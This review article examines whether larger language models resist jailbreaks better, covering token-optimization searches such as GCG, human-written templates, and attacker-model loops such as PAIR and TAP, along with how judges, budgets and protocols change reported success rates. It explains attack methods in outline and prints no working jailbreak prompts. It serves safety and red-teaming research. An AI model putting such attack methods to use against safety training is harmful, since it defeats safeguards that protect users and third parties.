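# How Model Size Affects Robustness to Token-Optimization, Template and LLM-Driven Jailbreaks

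## Jailbreaks and the three kinds of attack

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain it on a vast body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and act as an assistant. Because the pretraining text includes material on fraud, weapons and drugs, the model could help users with those subjects. Safety training, which is part of the later training, teaches it to refuse such help. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to do what it learned to refuse.

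Since at least 2022, researchers have asked whether larger models are harder to jailbreak than smaller ones. People make jailbreaks in very different ways, and model size may not matter equally for a string of gibberish found by a search algorithm and a persuasive story written by a person.

### Safety training and refusal

The most direct form of safety training is fine-tuning, continued training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Developers collect harmful queries, pair each one with a refusal and train the model on the pairs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and pick the better one, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. In *HarmBench*, a benchmark for automated attacks, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call the usual outcome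 a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out.

The refusal mechanism can err in both directions. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) traces needless refusals to the wording of the training queries. Harmful queries contain plenty of harmless phrasing, so the model learns to refuse that phrasing too and turns away users with innocent questions. In the other direction, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows OpenAI's o3 model answering a technical question about pyrotechnics in full, then refusing the same question when the wording sounded malicious.

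Their remedy, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, shifts the focus from the user's intent to the content of the answer. During reinforcement learning, each answer's reward is its helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, while a general answer without the dangerous details can still score well. This makes jailbreaks harder to count. A missing refusal was a fair sign of a jailbreak when models could only comply or refuse, but now someone has to judge whether a partial answer is unsafe.

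### How an experiment measures a jailbreak

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes a jailbreak formally. The attacker takes a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends the new prompt, T(P), to the model, which returns a response R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) is true. The judge compares the response with the original request instead of the disguised prompt, because the disguise may have changed the wording so much that the attacker's aim is no longer clear.

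An experiment therefore combines a set of harmful requests, an attack, a model under attack (the target) and a judge, which is the classifier or model that decides whether a response counts as compliance. The sets of requests are fairly small: 520 in AdvBench, an early and much-reused collection, and 510 in HarmBench. The headline number is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets the target to comply. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, for N attack prompts x₁ to x_N aimed at a behavior y,

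ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the target's response to the i-th prompt and c is the judge, which returns 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The formula does not specify how to count repeated attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) distinguishes a rate averaged over all attempts from one that counts a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success on every request. The rate averaged over attempts is 10 percent, but if the attacker gets ten tries per request and needs only one to succeed, the rate is about 65 percent. A success rate therefore means little without the attack budget, which is the number of queries, search steps or amount of computation the attacker may use on one request.

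The judges used to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded can also be unreliable. Early ones only searched the response for stock refusal phrases. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. The phrase-matching judge agreed with the experts 56 percent of the time and flagged 64 percent of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a suitable prompt agreed with the experts 91 percent of the time.

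Reputable judges can disagree about which of two models is less robust. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on the same 1,040 responses to one token-optimization attack, half from Llama-2-7B and half from Llama-3-8B. A human annotator found no real difference, with successes in 4.2 percent of the Llama 2 responses and 5.0 percent of the Llama 3 responses. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as the weaker model, at 4.4 percent to 1.9, but the gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 as the weaker, at 7.7 percent to 3.5, and that gap remained significant, though much of it came from the tool flagging refusals that mentioned bombs. Anyone who finds a gap of a few points between a small and a large model using a single judge should probably first check whether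 the judge caused it.

The baseline for measuring a jailbreak is the direct request, in which the target receives the harmful request plainly, with no attack applied. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 direct requests to eight models, then sent them again after applying known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08 percent to 18.65 percent overall, but the rate fell on a few models. Those models may be robust, they may react to the look of a jailbreak whatever it contains, or they may have failed to understand the transformed prompt. A low attack success rate against a small model may therefore mean only that the model didn't understand the attack.

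### What each kind of attack needs

Attackers differ in how much of the target model they can see. With white-box access, they have the model's parameters and architecture and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output. In practice, outside attackers have this access only to models whose developers have released the weights. With black-box access, attackers can only send prompts and read replies. Some interfaces also reveal partial information, such as the probabilities of individual tokens, which *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls gray-box access.

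A token-optimization attack is an automated search for a string of tokens that raises the probability of a compliant answer. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard example, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap, so it needs the target's weights. An attacker without the weights can run the search on stand-in models and send the resulting string unchanged to the target. Any prompt prepared against one model and used on another is called a transferred attack. Zou and colleagues optimized a string on open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and then tried it on commercial chatbots.

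Transfer complicates any comparison of model sizes. If a string optimized on a small stand-in fails on a large target, the target may be robust, or it may be too different from the stand-in. Zou and colleagues suspected that similarity helped their string transfer better to OpenAI's models, because one of their stand-ins had been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Chao and colleagues similarly note that testing a defense with prompts borrowed from an undefended model gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

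A template attack inserts any request into a fixed, human-written text, such as a role-play frame or a set of rules for the answer. The attacker needs no model weights, second model or feedback from the target, only the text, which someone has already written and may have posted online. Every target receives the same text, so models of different sizes can be compared cleanly. Developers can also collect popular templates and train against them.

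In an LLM-driven attack, a second language model, the attacker model, writes prompts and revises them in response to the target's answers. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) set up the basic loop, named PAIR, in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. The attacker model proposes a prompt, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker model receives the score and tries again. Tree of attacks with pruning (TAP), from *Tree of Attacks* by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), explores several variations at once and discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. These methods work on a black-box target but need to query it repeatedly. They still use far fewer queries than a token search such as GCG. Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR at most 90 queries per request and GCG about 256,000.

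Luo and Han sort attacks along the same lines, but the boundaries are not sharp. Xu and colleagues use seven categories, including multi-turn attacks and attacks that exploit a weakness in a particular language or encoding. Some methods combine two of the three kinds by having a language model mutate human-written templates. The three-way division is still useful for studying model size because it groups attacks by what the attacker needs, and an LLM-driven attack needs an attacking model, whose size can also vary.

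### Ganguli and colleagues and the first answer

Model size usually means the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A "7B" model has seven billion parameters.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a study from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drew attention to model size. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 US crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. The workers made 38,961 attempts. After each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end of each attempt they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

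Behind the assistant was one of twelve models, chosen at random and without the worker's knowledge. They came in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, with four variants of each:

- a plain language model that had seen one example conversation;
- the same model with fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior in its prompt;
- a version that generated sixteen replies and showed the worker the two that a preference model ranked least harmful;
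- a model that had gone through RLHF.

Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other variants showed no trend with size. The variant that filtered its own replies was the hardest to attack overall, and the team thought this was largely because it was evasive. At 52 billion parameters, the RLHF model was about as hard to attack as that variant.

The RLHF models improve with size on only one of the study's two measures, the lowest harmlessness score that a preference model gave any reply in a conversation. The workers' own ratings of success show no clear trend for any variant. Those ratings were noisy. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, agreement between them and the original workers reached a Fleiss's kappa of only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. The harmlessness score has a different problem. RLHF trains a model to score well with this kind of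 preference model, so the team expected the RLHF models to do well on it by design. Each RLHF model was also trained with a preference model of its own size, up to 52 billion parameters, so the larger models had larger preference models too.

About 80 percent of the attempts came from roughly 50 workers, and some workers were much better at the task than others, but the results held when the team controlled statistically for individual skill, the harmfulness of what the worker intended, and the recruitment platform.

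The study supports only the fairly narrow claim that, among models trained with RLHF, larger ones were more robust to people improvising attacks in conversation. Robustness was measured by a score related to that training. The study included no token-optimization attacks. Among automated attacks, LLM-driven ones are probably the most similar to what the workers did, since the workers also adjusted to the target's replies. In informal testing, the team also found that the RLHF model would produce offensive material if asked to play a malevolent character, but the data they released doesn't include this kind of attack.

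### Why size might help, and why it might hurt

Larger models might resist jailbreaks better because they understand more. A larger model could tell that a short story is really a request for instructions, or that a series of innocent questions adds up to something harmful, where a small model responds to surface features. If safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, a model that recognizes them better should refuse more of them. The RLHF trend fits this explanation. So does the absence of a trend in the plain models, since better understanding couldn't improve refusals in models that had never learned to refuse.

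Larger models' greater abilities could also make them easier to jailbreak. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. Scale does not remove this conflict, which comes from what the training rewards. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers far more than safety training does, so a model may be able to answer a request in an obscure encoding that its safety training never included. Scale could make this problem worse, because a larger model picks up more such abilities, while a small one would only be confused by the request. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need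 to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. However, they did not measure the effect of size, since they tested three commercial models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3) without varying the number of parameters.

Both intuitions could hold at once, with the balance depending on whether safety training keeps pace with everything else the model learns. Because both concern how well a model understands a prompt, they apply naturally to templates and conversational attacks. They give little guidance on token-optimization strings, which usually have no meaning for a model to see through or fall for. When another language model writes the prompts, the result also depends on how capable that attacker is, since a large target may recognize a clumsy manipulation and still give in to a skillful one.

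## What counts as a bigger model and a more robust one

Testing either intuition requires a measure of size and a measure of robustness. Researchers use several of each, so two studies can disagree about whether larger models are harder to break because they measured different things.

### Parameters, capability and compute

Most jailbreak studies measure size in parameters. Developers of open models publish the number, often in the model's name, and it largely determines how much computation each step of a gradient-based search such as GCG needs. But parameter count is a useful guide to capability only among models that one developer trained in much the same way. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 can beat a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on many tests. The count is also ambiguous for some architectures. Mixtral 8x7B, one of the models in HarmBench, has about 47 billion parameters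 but uses only about 13 billion of them for any one token, so a study could reasonably classify it by either number.

Another option is to rank models by benchmark score. A common choice is MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including mathematics, law and health. Most questions have ten answer choices, so guessing scores about 10 percent. Benchmark scores come closer to measuring how well a model understands a prompt, which is what the two intuitions are about. Researchers can also measure them for commercial models with secret parameter counts. But scores depend on how the tester words the prompts, and a model that saw the questions in training will score too high.

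Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually approximated for pretraining as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens and Llama 2 70B on about 2 trillion, which gives roughly 7 × 10²³ operations for Llama 3 8B and 8 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B. The two models are almost the same size by this measure, although Llama 2 70B has about nine times as many parameters.

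A model series is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases together with similar training. Within a series, the three measures normally rise together, so it hardly matters which one a study uses. The choice starts to matter when a study puts models from several developers on one axis.

### Two senses of robustness

Because the attack success rate depends on the attack budget, it helps to think of it as a curve, S(b), the share of requests an attack breaks with budget b. A model can be more robust in the sense that S(b) is lower at some fixed budget. It can also be more robust in the sense that the attacker needs a larger budget to reach some fixed success rate, say half of the requests. If one model's curve lies below the other's at every budget, the two definitions agree. If the curves cross, they may not. Take two invented models and an attack that queries the target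 repeatedly:

| Queries allowed per request | Small model | Large model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 30% | 10% |
| 100 | 40% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 80% |

At 100 queries the large model is more robust, with 35 percent of requests broken against 40 percent for the small one. But to break half of the requests, an attacker needs between 100 and 1,000 queries on the large model, while 1,000 are not enough on the small one. This could happen if the small model complies quickly with easy requests but is unable to answer the others, while the large model refuses more steadily but can answer nearly everything once it complies. A study that stopped at 100 queries would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that continued to 1,000.

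Which model is more robust can also depend on the unit used to measure the attacker's budget. Suppose an attack's success rate rises identically with the number of queries on two models, but each query to the larger one takes ten times the computation. The models would be equally robust against an attacker whose queries are limited because a commercial service blocks suspicious accounts. An attacker running both models on rented hardware would pay ten times as much to break the larger one.

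### Different series, floors and ceilings

Safety training differs so much between developers that a comparison across series may reveal almost nothing about the effect of size. HarmBench contains a fairly clean example in Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat, which are the same size and both start from the pretrained Llama 2 7B. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on conversations with commercial chatbots, while Meta put Llama 2 Chat through several rounds of manual red teaming. On the 200 requests in HarmBench's standard category, GCG succeeded 90.0 percent of the time against Vicuna and 34.5 percent against Llama 2 Chat. If a study compared a small model from one series with a large model from the other, robustness would appear to rise with size if the larger model were Llama 2 Chat and to fall if it were Vicuna.

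Success rates near 0 or 100 percent hide differences in robustness between models. In the same benchmark, a set of human-written templates succeeded on 0.1 percent of attempts against Llama 2 7B Chat. AutoDAN, an automated method that evolves such templates, reached 97.5 percent against Zephyr 7B, which its developers had not trained to avoid harmful output. A larger model could hardly have a much lower rate than the first or a much higher rate than the second. An observed rate of zero can also hide real differences, because at the usual 95 percent confidence level, no successes in 200 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent, and no successes in 50 requests with up to about 6 percent.

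One solution is to change the budget until the success rates fall near the middle of the range. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 direct requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and got no successes with one reply per request. With 100 replies per request, at their software's default sampling settings, even the strictest of the three judges in that experiment found at least one success for half of the requests. In an informal check by hand, the share was 42 percent.

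Another way is to compare log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), instead of the rates themselves. This stretches both ends of the scale, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 67 percent. It also helps with benchmark scores, which bunch up near the top as models improve. It doesn't work for rates of exactly 0 or 100 percent, where the log-odds are infinite.

### Willingness and ability

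A small model may also look robust because it can't do what the attacker asks. Mazeika and colleagues score whether the model tried instead of how well it did, so that incompetence mostly doesn't lower the attack success rate. If the attacker asks for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, code that doesn't run still counts as a success as long as the model clearly tried to write one.

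Mazeika and colleagues make one exception, for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. It is hard to tell a failed attempt at a song lyric from a new lyric in the same style, so for these requests the judge checks whether the protected text appears. When asked directly, Alibaba's Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters produced the copyrighted text 4, 10 and 26 percent of the time. On the standard requests, where an attempt was enough, they complied 7.0, 9.5 and 8.5 percent of the time. If the copyright figures were used to measure robustness, the largest model would seem more than six times as easy to break as the smallest, but the researchers suspect that smaller models couldn't reproduce the text.

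Other judges score quality on purpose. The StrongREJECT criteria, which Nguyen and colleagues gave to one of their three judges, a Qwen3 model, combine a refusal mark r (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise) with ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is:

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

They counted a score above 0.5 as a success. If a small model complies but its vague answer earns a 2 and a 3, it scores 0.375 and the attack counts as a failure. A larger model that complies just as readily might earn two 4s, for a score of 0.75, and the attack counts as a success. This scoring is reasonable for measuring how much harm an attacker can get out of a model, but misleading for measuring whether the safety training held.

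Some researchers first send each request without an attack and keep only the ones the target refuses. A refusal is some evidence that the model understood the request, and dropping the rest keeps the attack's success rate from including requests the model would have answered anyway. Including them can greatly inflate the rate. Zephyr 7B complied with 83.0 percent of HarmBench's standard requests when Mazeika and colleagues sent them directly, so GCG's 90.5 percent success rate against it is a gain of only 7.5 points.

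The filter complicates comparisons of size because it gives each model its own set of requests. A weakly trained small model may refuse only the most blatant requests, which are probably also the ones it is most likely to keep refusing under attack. Testing every model only on the requests that all of them refused avoids this, although the shared set may be small. A refusal also doesn't prove that the model could have answered, so it makes sense to use the filter with a judge that scores attempts.

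### How much the protocol moves the numbers

Published success rates for GCG against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat include 2, 34.5 and 54 percent, so the differences are not due to model size.

| Success rate of GCG | Where it appears | Requests | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 54% | Chao and colleagues (PAIR) and Mehrotra and colleagues (TAP) | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4, top rating only |
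| 34.5% | Mazeika and colleagues (HarmBench) | 200 standard behaviors | fine-tuned Llama 2 13B |
| 2% | Chao and colleagues (PAIR), 2024 revision | 100 from JailbreakBench | Llama Guard |

The 54 percent appears in two papers because Mehrotra and colleagues copied it from the PAIR paper and did not run GCG again. Chao and colleagues had obtained it with replies of 150 tokens, counting only those that GPT-4 rated 10 out of 10. Their July 2024 revision keeps this result in an appendix. The 2 percent comes from a new experiment in the revision's main text, which used different requests and Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, as the judge.

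In their own comparison with human labels, Llama Guard missed 47 percent of the jailbreaks, while GPT-4 missed 7 percent. These misses can't be the whole explanation, because missing about half of the jailbreaks would only lower 54 percent to about 30. The rest could come from the new requests, chance, or Llama Guard doing worse on GCG's output than it does on average.

HarmBench uses its own requests, replies of up to 512 tokens and a judge that accepts flawed attempts. The choice of requests alone greatly affects the success rate. GCG succeeded against this same model on 58.0 percent of the HarmBench requests that come with a passage of context and on 3.0 percent of the copyright requests.

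Changing only the judge can produce a spread of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG on the 50 AdvBench requests selected by Chao and colleagues and scored the same replies from Llama 2 7B Chat in three ways. The attack success rate was 34 percent when they matched refusal phrases, 4 percent with a classifier trained on human preferences, and 18 percent with a Qwen3 model applying the StrongREJECT criteria.

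Their most extreme case was an attack that translates requests into languages with little training text. Across three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, it scored 96.0 percent with phrase matching, 62.7 percent with the classifier and 2.7 percent with the Qwen3 judge. It ranked first of eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The team read Vicuna's 50 replies and found that 31 were translations of the request back into English. Vicuna had misread the task, and phrase matching counted these replies as jailbreaks because they contained no refusal. A small model that often misreads requests could look very weak or very robust, depending on the judge.

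No judge was always the strictest. A template that wraps the request in a science-fiction story had a success rate of 0 percent under the classifier and 37.3 percent under the Qwen3 judge.

The number of attempts changed the results just as much. Against Vicuna, that story template succeeded on 32 percent of the requests, and an attack that uses a language model to rephrase the request succeeded on 64 percent. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed the template five replies instead of one, which raised its success rate to 66 percent, and cut the rephrasing attack from five parallel searches to one, which lowered its rate to 16 percent. They ran each experiment once, on three small models, and did not check the Qwen3 judge independently, so the figures are weak evidence about which attack is best. They are better evidence that comparisons between templates and LLM-driven attacks should allow each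 the same number of attempts.

Chance affects results even when the protocol is fixed. Language models usually choose each token at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied this randomness in both targets and judges, running four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on targets of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row from the judge, instead of one, lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared with the judge at temperature 0, so it came entirely from randomness in the judge's verdicts.

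Two of their findings concern model size. They judged the attacks with 8-billion- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard, and the larger judge gave lower success rates. The gap grew with the size of the target and reached 20 points at 70 billion parameters, so a researcher using only the larger judge might mistake part of it for robustness in the larger targets. Raising the target's temperature while the attack searched for prompts had no consistent effect on the small targets but raised success against the 70-billion-parameter one by up to 18 points. Both findings are tentative because the team used only ten requests, so one changed verdict could move a success rate by ten points, and because the 1-billion-parameter Llama target came from a later release than the two larger ones.

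Attacks also have settings, and most studies report results for only one combination of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests with nine combinations of attacker-model instructions and number of rounds. Against Mistral 7B, the best combination succeeded on 69 percent of the requests, and the nine averaged 39.7 percent. They measure the gap as (best − mean)/best, which is 0.425 here and would be 0 if all combinations did equally well. Different combinations succeeded on different requests, and at least one combination succeeded on 88 percent of the requests.

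They did the same with an attack that teaches the target a made-up code and then sends the request in that code. The best of 36 combinations succeeded on 81 percent of requests against Mistral 7B and 52 percent against Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a twelfth of the parameters. With PAIR, Qwen3 was the more vulnerable model, and the best combination succeeded on 75 percent of requests against it. The two models come from different developers, so size may not explain these differences. Still, the result for the encoded attack fits the idea that a very small model is partly safe from an encoded request because it struggles to learn the code.

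### Conditions for a fair comparison

A study that aims to isolate the effect of size would need to meet most of these conditions:

- The models belong to one series and have had the same safety training. The researchers repeat the comparison on other series, since a trend in one could be a quirk of its developer.
- Every model gets the same requests, and enough of them. With 50 requests and success rates near one half, chance alone can easily put a gap of up to 20 points between two equally robust models. With 200 requests it is about 10 points.
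- The attack has the same budget at every size, in a stated unit, and the researchers report several budgets. Direct requests get as many tries as the attack does.
- The researchers tune the attack's settings for each target, or pool the same range of settings for all of them. Settings chosen on a small model may make a larger one look robust.
- One judge scores all sizes. People check a sample of its verdicts at each size separately, because a judge may make different mistakes on the longer and more fluent answers of a large model.
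- The score separates whether the model tried from how good the answer was.
- The success rates stay clear of 0 and 100 percent at some budget for every model in the comparison.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. Developers often release only two to four sizes in a series, so even a careful study has just a few data points to judge a trend from.

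## Token optimization against larger models

The strings that GCG finds are usually gibberish, so a larger model's better understanding is unlikely to help against them. If size protects a model from this kind of attack, it must do so another way, perhaps by making a working string harder to find.

### What the search optimizes

GCG adds a string of tokens to the harmful request and keeps changing it until the target is likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Zou and colleagues measure how far the search still has to go with a loss, the negative log probability of a compliant opening:

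L(x) = −log p(y | x) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the whole prompt, including the string, and y is an opening sentence that agrees to the request and restates it. If the target model gives that sentence a probability of one in a million, the loss is about 13.8 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69.

The loss covers only the opening of the response because a harmful request has many possible answers and the attacker doesn't need any particular one. Zou and colleagues expected that a model that had started to comply would continue. The opening restates the request because optimizing only for a word of agreement might produce a string that changes the subject, and the model would then agree to something harmless.

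At each step, GCG uses gradients to estimate which token swaps would lower the loss most, runs the model on a sample of those, and keeps the best one. Trying every vocabulary token in every position would take hundreds of thousands of model runs per step.

A low loss doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) followed the search on one request to Llama 2 7B Chat. Strings with a lower loss were more likely to work, but some with a low loss failed and many with a higher loss succeeded. In the failures, most of the loss came from the first token of the opening. Suppose the opening has ten tokens, and one string gives the first a probability of 5 percent and each of the others 99 percent. Its total loss is about 3.1. Another string that gives every token a probability of 70 percent has a higher loss, about 3.6, yet it is much more likely to get the answer started. With the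 first string, the target will probably begin with a refusal and then tend to keep refusing.

### Why size might matter, and why it might not

One reason to expect larger models to resist GCG is that the search may be harder. GCG changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck on a string that no single swap improves, even though other strings have much lower loss. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li et al., 2025) suggests that the loss varies in a more complex way from string to string in larger models, which makes the search less likely to find strings with low loss.

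This claim must be about the shape of the landscape, because the number of possible strings doesn't depend on the number of parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens, whether the target has ten million parameters or ten billion.

Token searches do get stuck. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion attacked Google's Gemma 7B with a search that swaps tokens at random. Beyond a certain length, longer strings ended up with a worse loss. Having more tokens to adjust should allow a loss at least as good, so they attributed the result to the complex loss landscape. They ran this test on only one model, so it doesn't show whether the difficulty grows with model size.

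Each step also takes more computation on a larger model. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and computing gradients takes about four more. A step against a model with 12 billion parameters therefore takes roughly a thousand times as much computation as a step against one with 12 million. This protects the larger model from an attacker with a fixed amount of computation, but not from one who can run the same number of steps whatever the model's size.

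A larger model may also have learned its refusals better. It would then give the compliant opening a lower probability, so the search would have to raise that probability further, and the model might still go back to refusing after producing the opening. However, this depends on safety training at least as much as on size, as the gap between Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat in HarmBench showed.

The main argument on the other side is that GCG needs only the target's probabilities and gradients, and a large model supplies these as readily as a small one. There is some evidence that the control an attacker gains from them doesn't shrink with size. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, altered activations, the internal vectors into which a model converts its input tokens, until the model produced an arbitrary sequence of random tokens. Fort defined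 a model's attack resistance, χ, as the number of input bits that an attacker must control to fix one bit of output:

χ = d·p / (κ·log₂V)

where d is the number of activation values per token, p the number of bits in each value, V the size of the vocabulary, and κ the number of output tokens that the attacker can dictate through the activations of one input token. For five models in the Pythia series, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, χ came to 21.7, 21.7, 15.0, 16.3 and 25.0. There is no clear trend, although the largest model is 40 times the size of the smallest. Microsoft's Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, which both have 1.3 billion parameters, came out at 49.0 and 26.8, so training apparently made more difference than size.

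Fort's theory predicts that an attacker who swaps tokens can control 1/χ output tokens per swapped token. This formula doesn't include the model's width, d, so if χ doesn't change with size, a swapped token should give as much control over a large model as over a small one. This doesn't show that large models are as easy to jailbreak as small ones, because Fort tested token swaps only on the 70-million-parameter model, where it took about eight swapped tokens to control one output token, and the Pythia models have had no safety training.

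An attacker can also run the search for longer. Whether this overcomes a larger model's advantage depends on how attack success grows with the number of search steps at each model size.

### Classifiers from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the most systematic experiments on this question. They attacked Pythia models of 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion. The Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, share an architecture and a public pretraining set of about 300 billion tokens, so they differ in little besides size, but they are weak by modern standards. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models are much stronger, but Alibaba put them through several stages of training after pretraining and has not released their training data.

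Most of the experiments do not involve jailbreaks in the usual sense. The team turned the models into classifiers by replacing the final layer and fine-tuning each model on 20,000 examples of a task. The six tasks each had two possible answers:

- Spam: whether an email is spam;
- IMDB: whether a film review is positive;
- Helpful: which of two conversations contains the more helpful assistant;
- Harmless: which of two conversations contains the more harmless assistant;
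- PasswordMatch: whether two passwords are the same;
- WordLength: which of two words is longer.

An attack succeeds if the model classified the example correctly beforehand and misclassifies it after the attacker adds a string. This test needs no judge and works even on very small models. Before any attack, the smallest Pythia model had an accuracy of 98.0 percent on Spam and 86.1 percent on IMDB. Helpful and Harmless were much harder, and no model reached 75 percent on either.

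The team used three attacks. They set GCG to optimize for the wrong label instead of the compliant opening. BEAST builds a string one token at a time from a small language model's suggestions, keeping the candidates with the lowest loss, and doesn't use gradients. RandomToken, the baseline, tries random strings until one works or the budget runs out.

GCG ran for the same number of steps at every model size within a task, but the number differed between tasks. It ran for ten steps on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch and two on the other three tasks. The team chose these numbers to keep success rates away from 0 and 100 percent. Success rates are therefore comparable across model sizes within a task, but mostly not between tasks.

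Larger Pythia models were often more robust. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost 100 percent of the time against the smallest model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. But on Spam, it succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against the 123.7-million-parameter one, and on WordLength, larger models were no more robust. In Qwen2.5, size seemed to help somewhat on IMDB and Harmless but not on Spam, and it had no obvious effect on Helpful. Robustness also generally differed less between sizes than in Pythia. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes and suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining set, much of it generated by larger models, also contributed.

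Some of the irregularity is probably chance. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając et al., 2024), a preview of the work on Pythia, reported that the random seed and the choice of pretraining checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) could affect robustness more than a doubling in size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. Howe, Zając and colleagues fine-tuned models of up to about 1 billion parameters from several checkpoints in the last 3 percent of pretraining, and robustness still varied a lot among the larger ones. They attribute this to training finding many different solutions that classify ordinary examples equally well, only some of which resist attack. EleutherAI trained each size of Pythia only once, so a surprisingly weak or strong model in the middle of the range may just reflect luck in pretraining.

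The 2025 study includes one test of actual jailbreaks. The team ran GCG on the safety-trained Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, using harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and GPT-4o as the judge. They counted only requests that the model had refused when asked directly. In this test, robustness rose steadily with model size.

The attack was tested only on requests that each model had refused when asked directly. The smallest model refused 55.6 percent of them and the largest refused 98.1 percent, so the set of tested requests differed at each size. This filter can make a weak model look more robust than it is, because only the most blatant requests remain. The observed trend is in the opposite direction, so the filter is unlikely to have caused it.

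Howe and colleagues think the trend appears because the Instruct models have had safety training and larger models learn more from each training example, as they found in separate adversarial-training experiments. The Qwen2.5 classifiers fit this explanation, since they had no safety training and showed no reliable trend. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the Instruct models generated answers while the classifiers chose between two labels. It also isn't known whether Alibaba gave every size the same safety training.

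### Longer searches

Howe and colleagues also varied how much computation the attacker could use. Success rates rose smoothly with computation for all three attacks and at every model size. Attacks on larger Pythia models consistently needed more steps to reach a given success rate, but attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers of steps.

To compare models of different sizes, the team divided the attack's computation by the computation used to pretrain the target. Every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so attack and pretraining computation both grow in proportion to the number of parameters, and a given number of attack steps is the same fraction at every size. On Spam, GCG reached a success rate of about 50 percent against Pythia with a millionth of the pretraining computation. The fractions for Qwen2.5 are less certain because the team had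 to estimate the number of training tokens. They also corrected one of the figures for the largest Pythia model by hand, because a bug had undercounted its operations.

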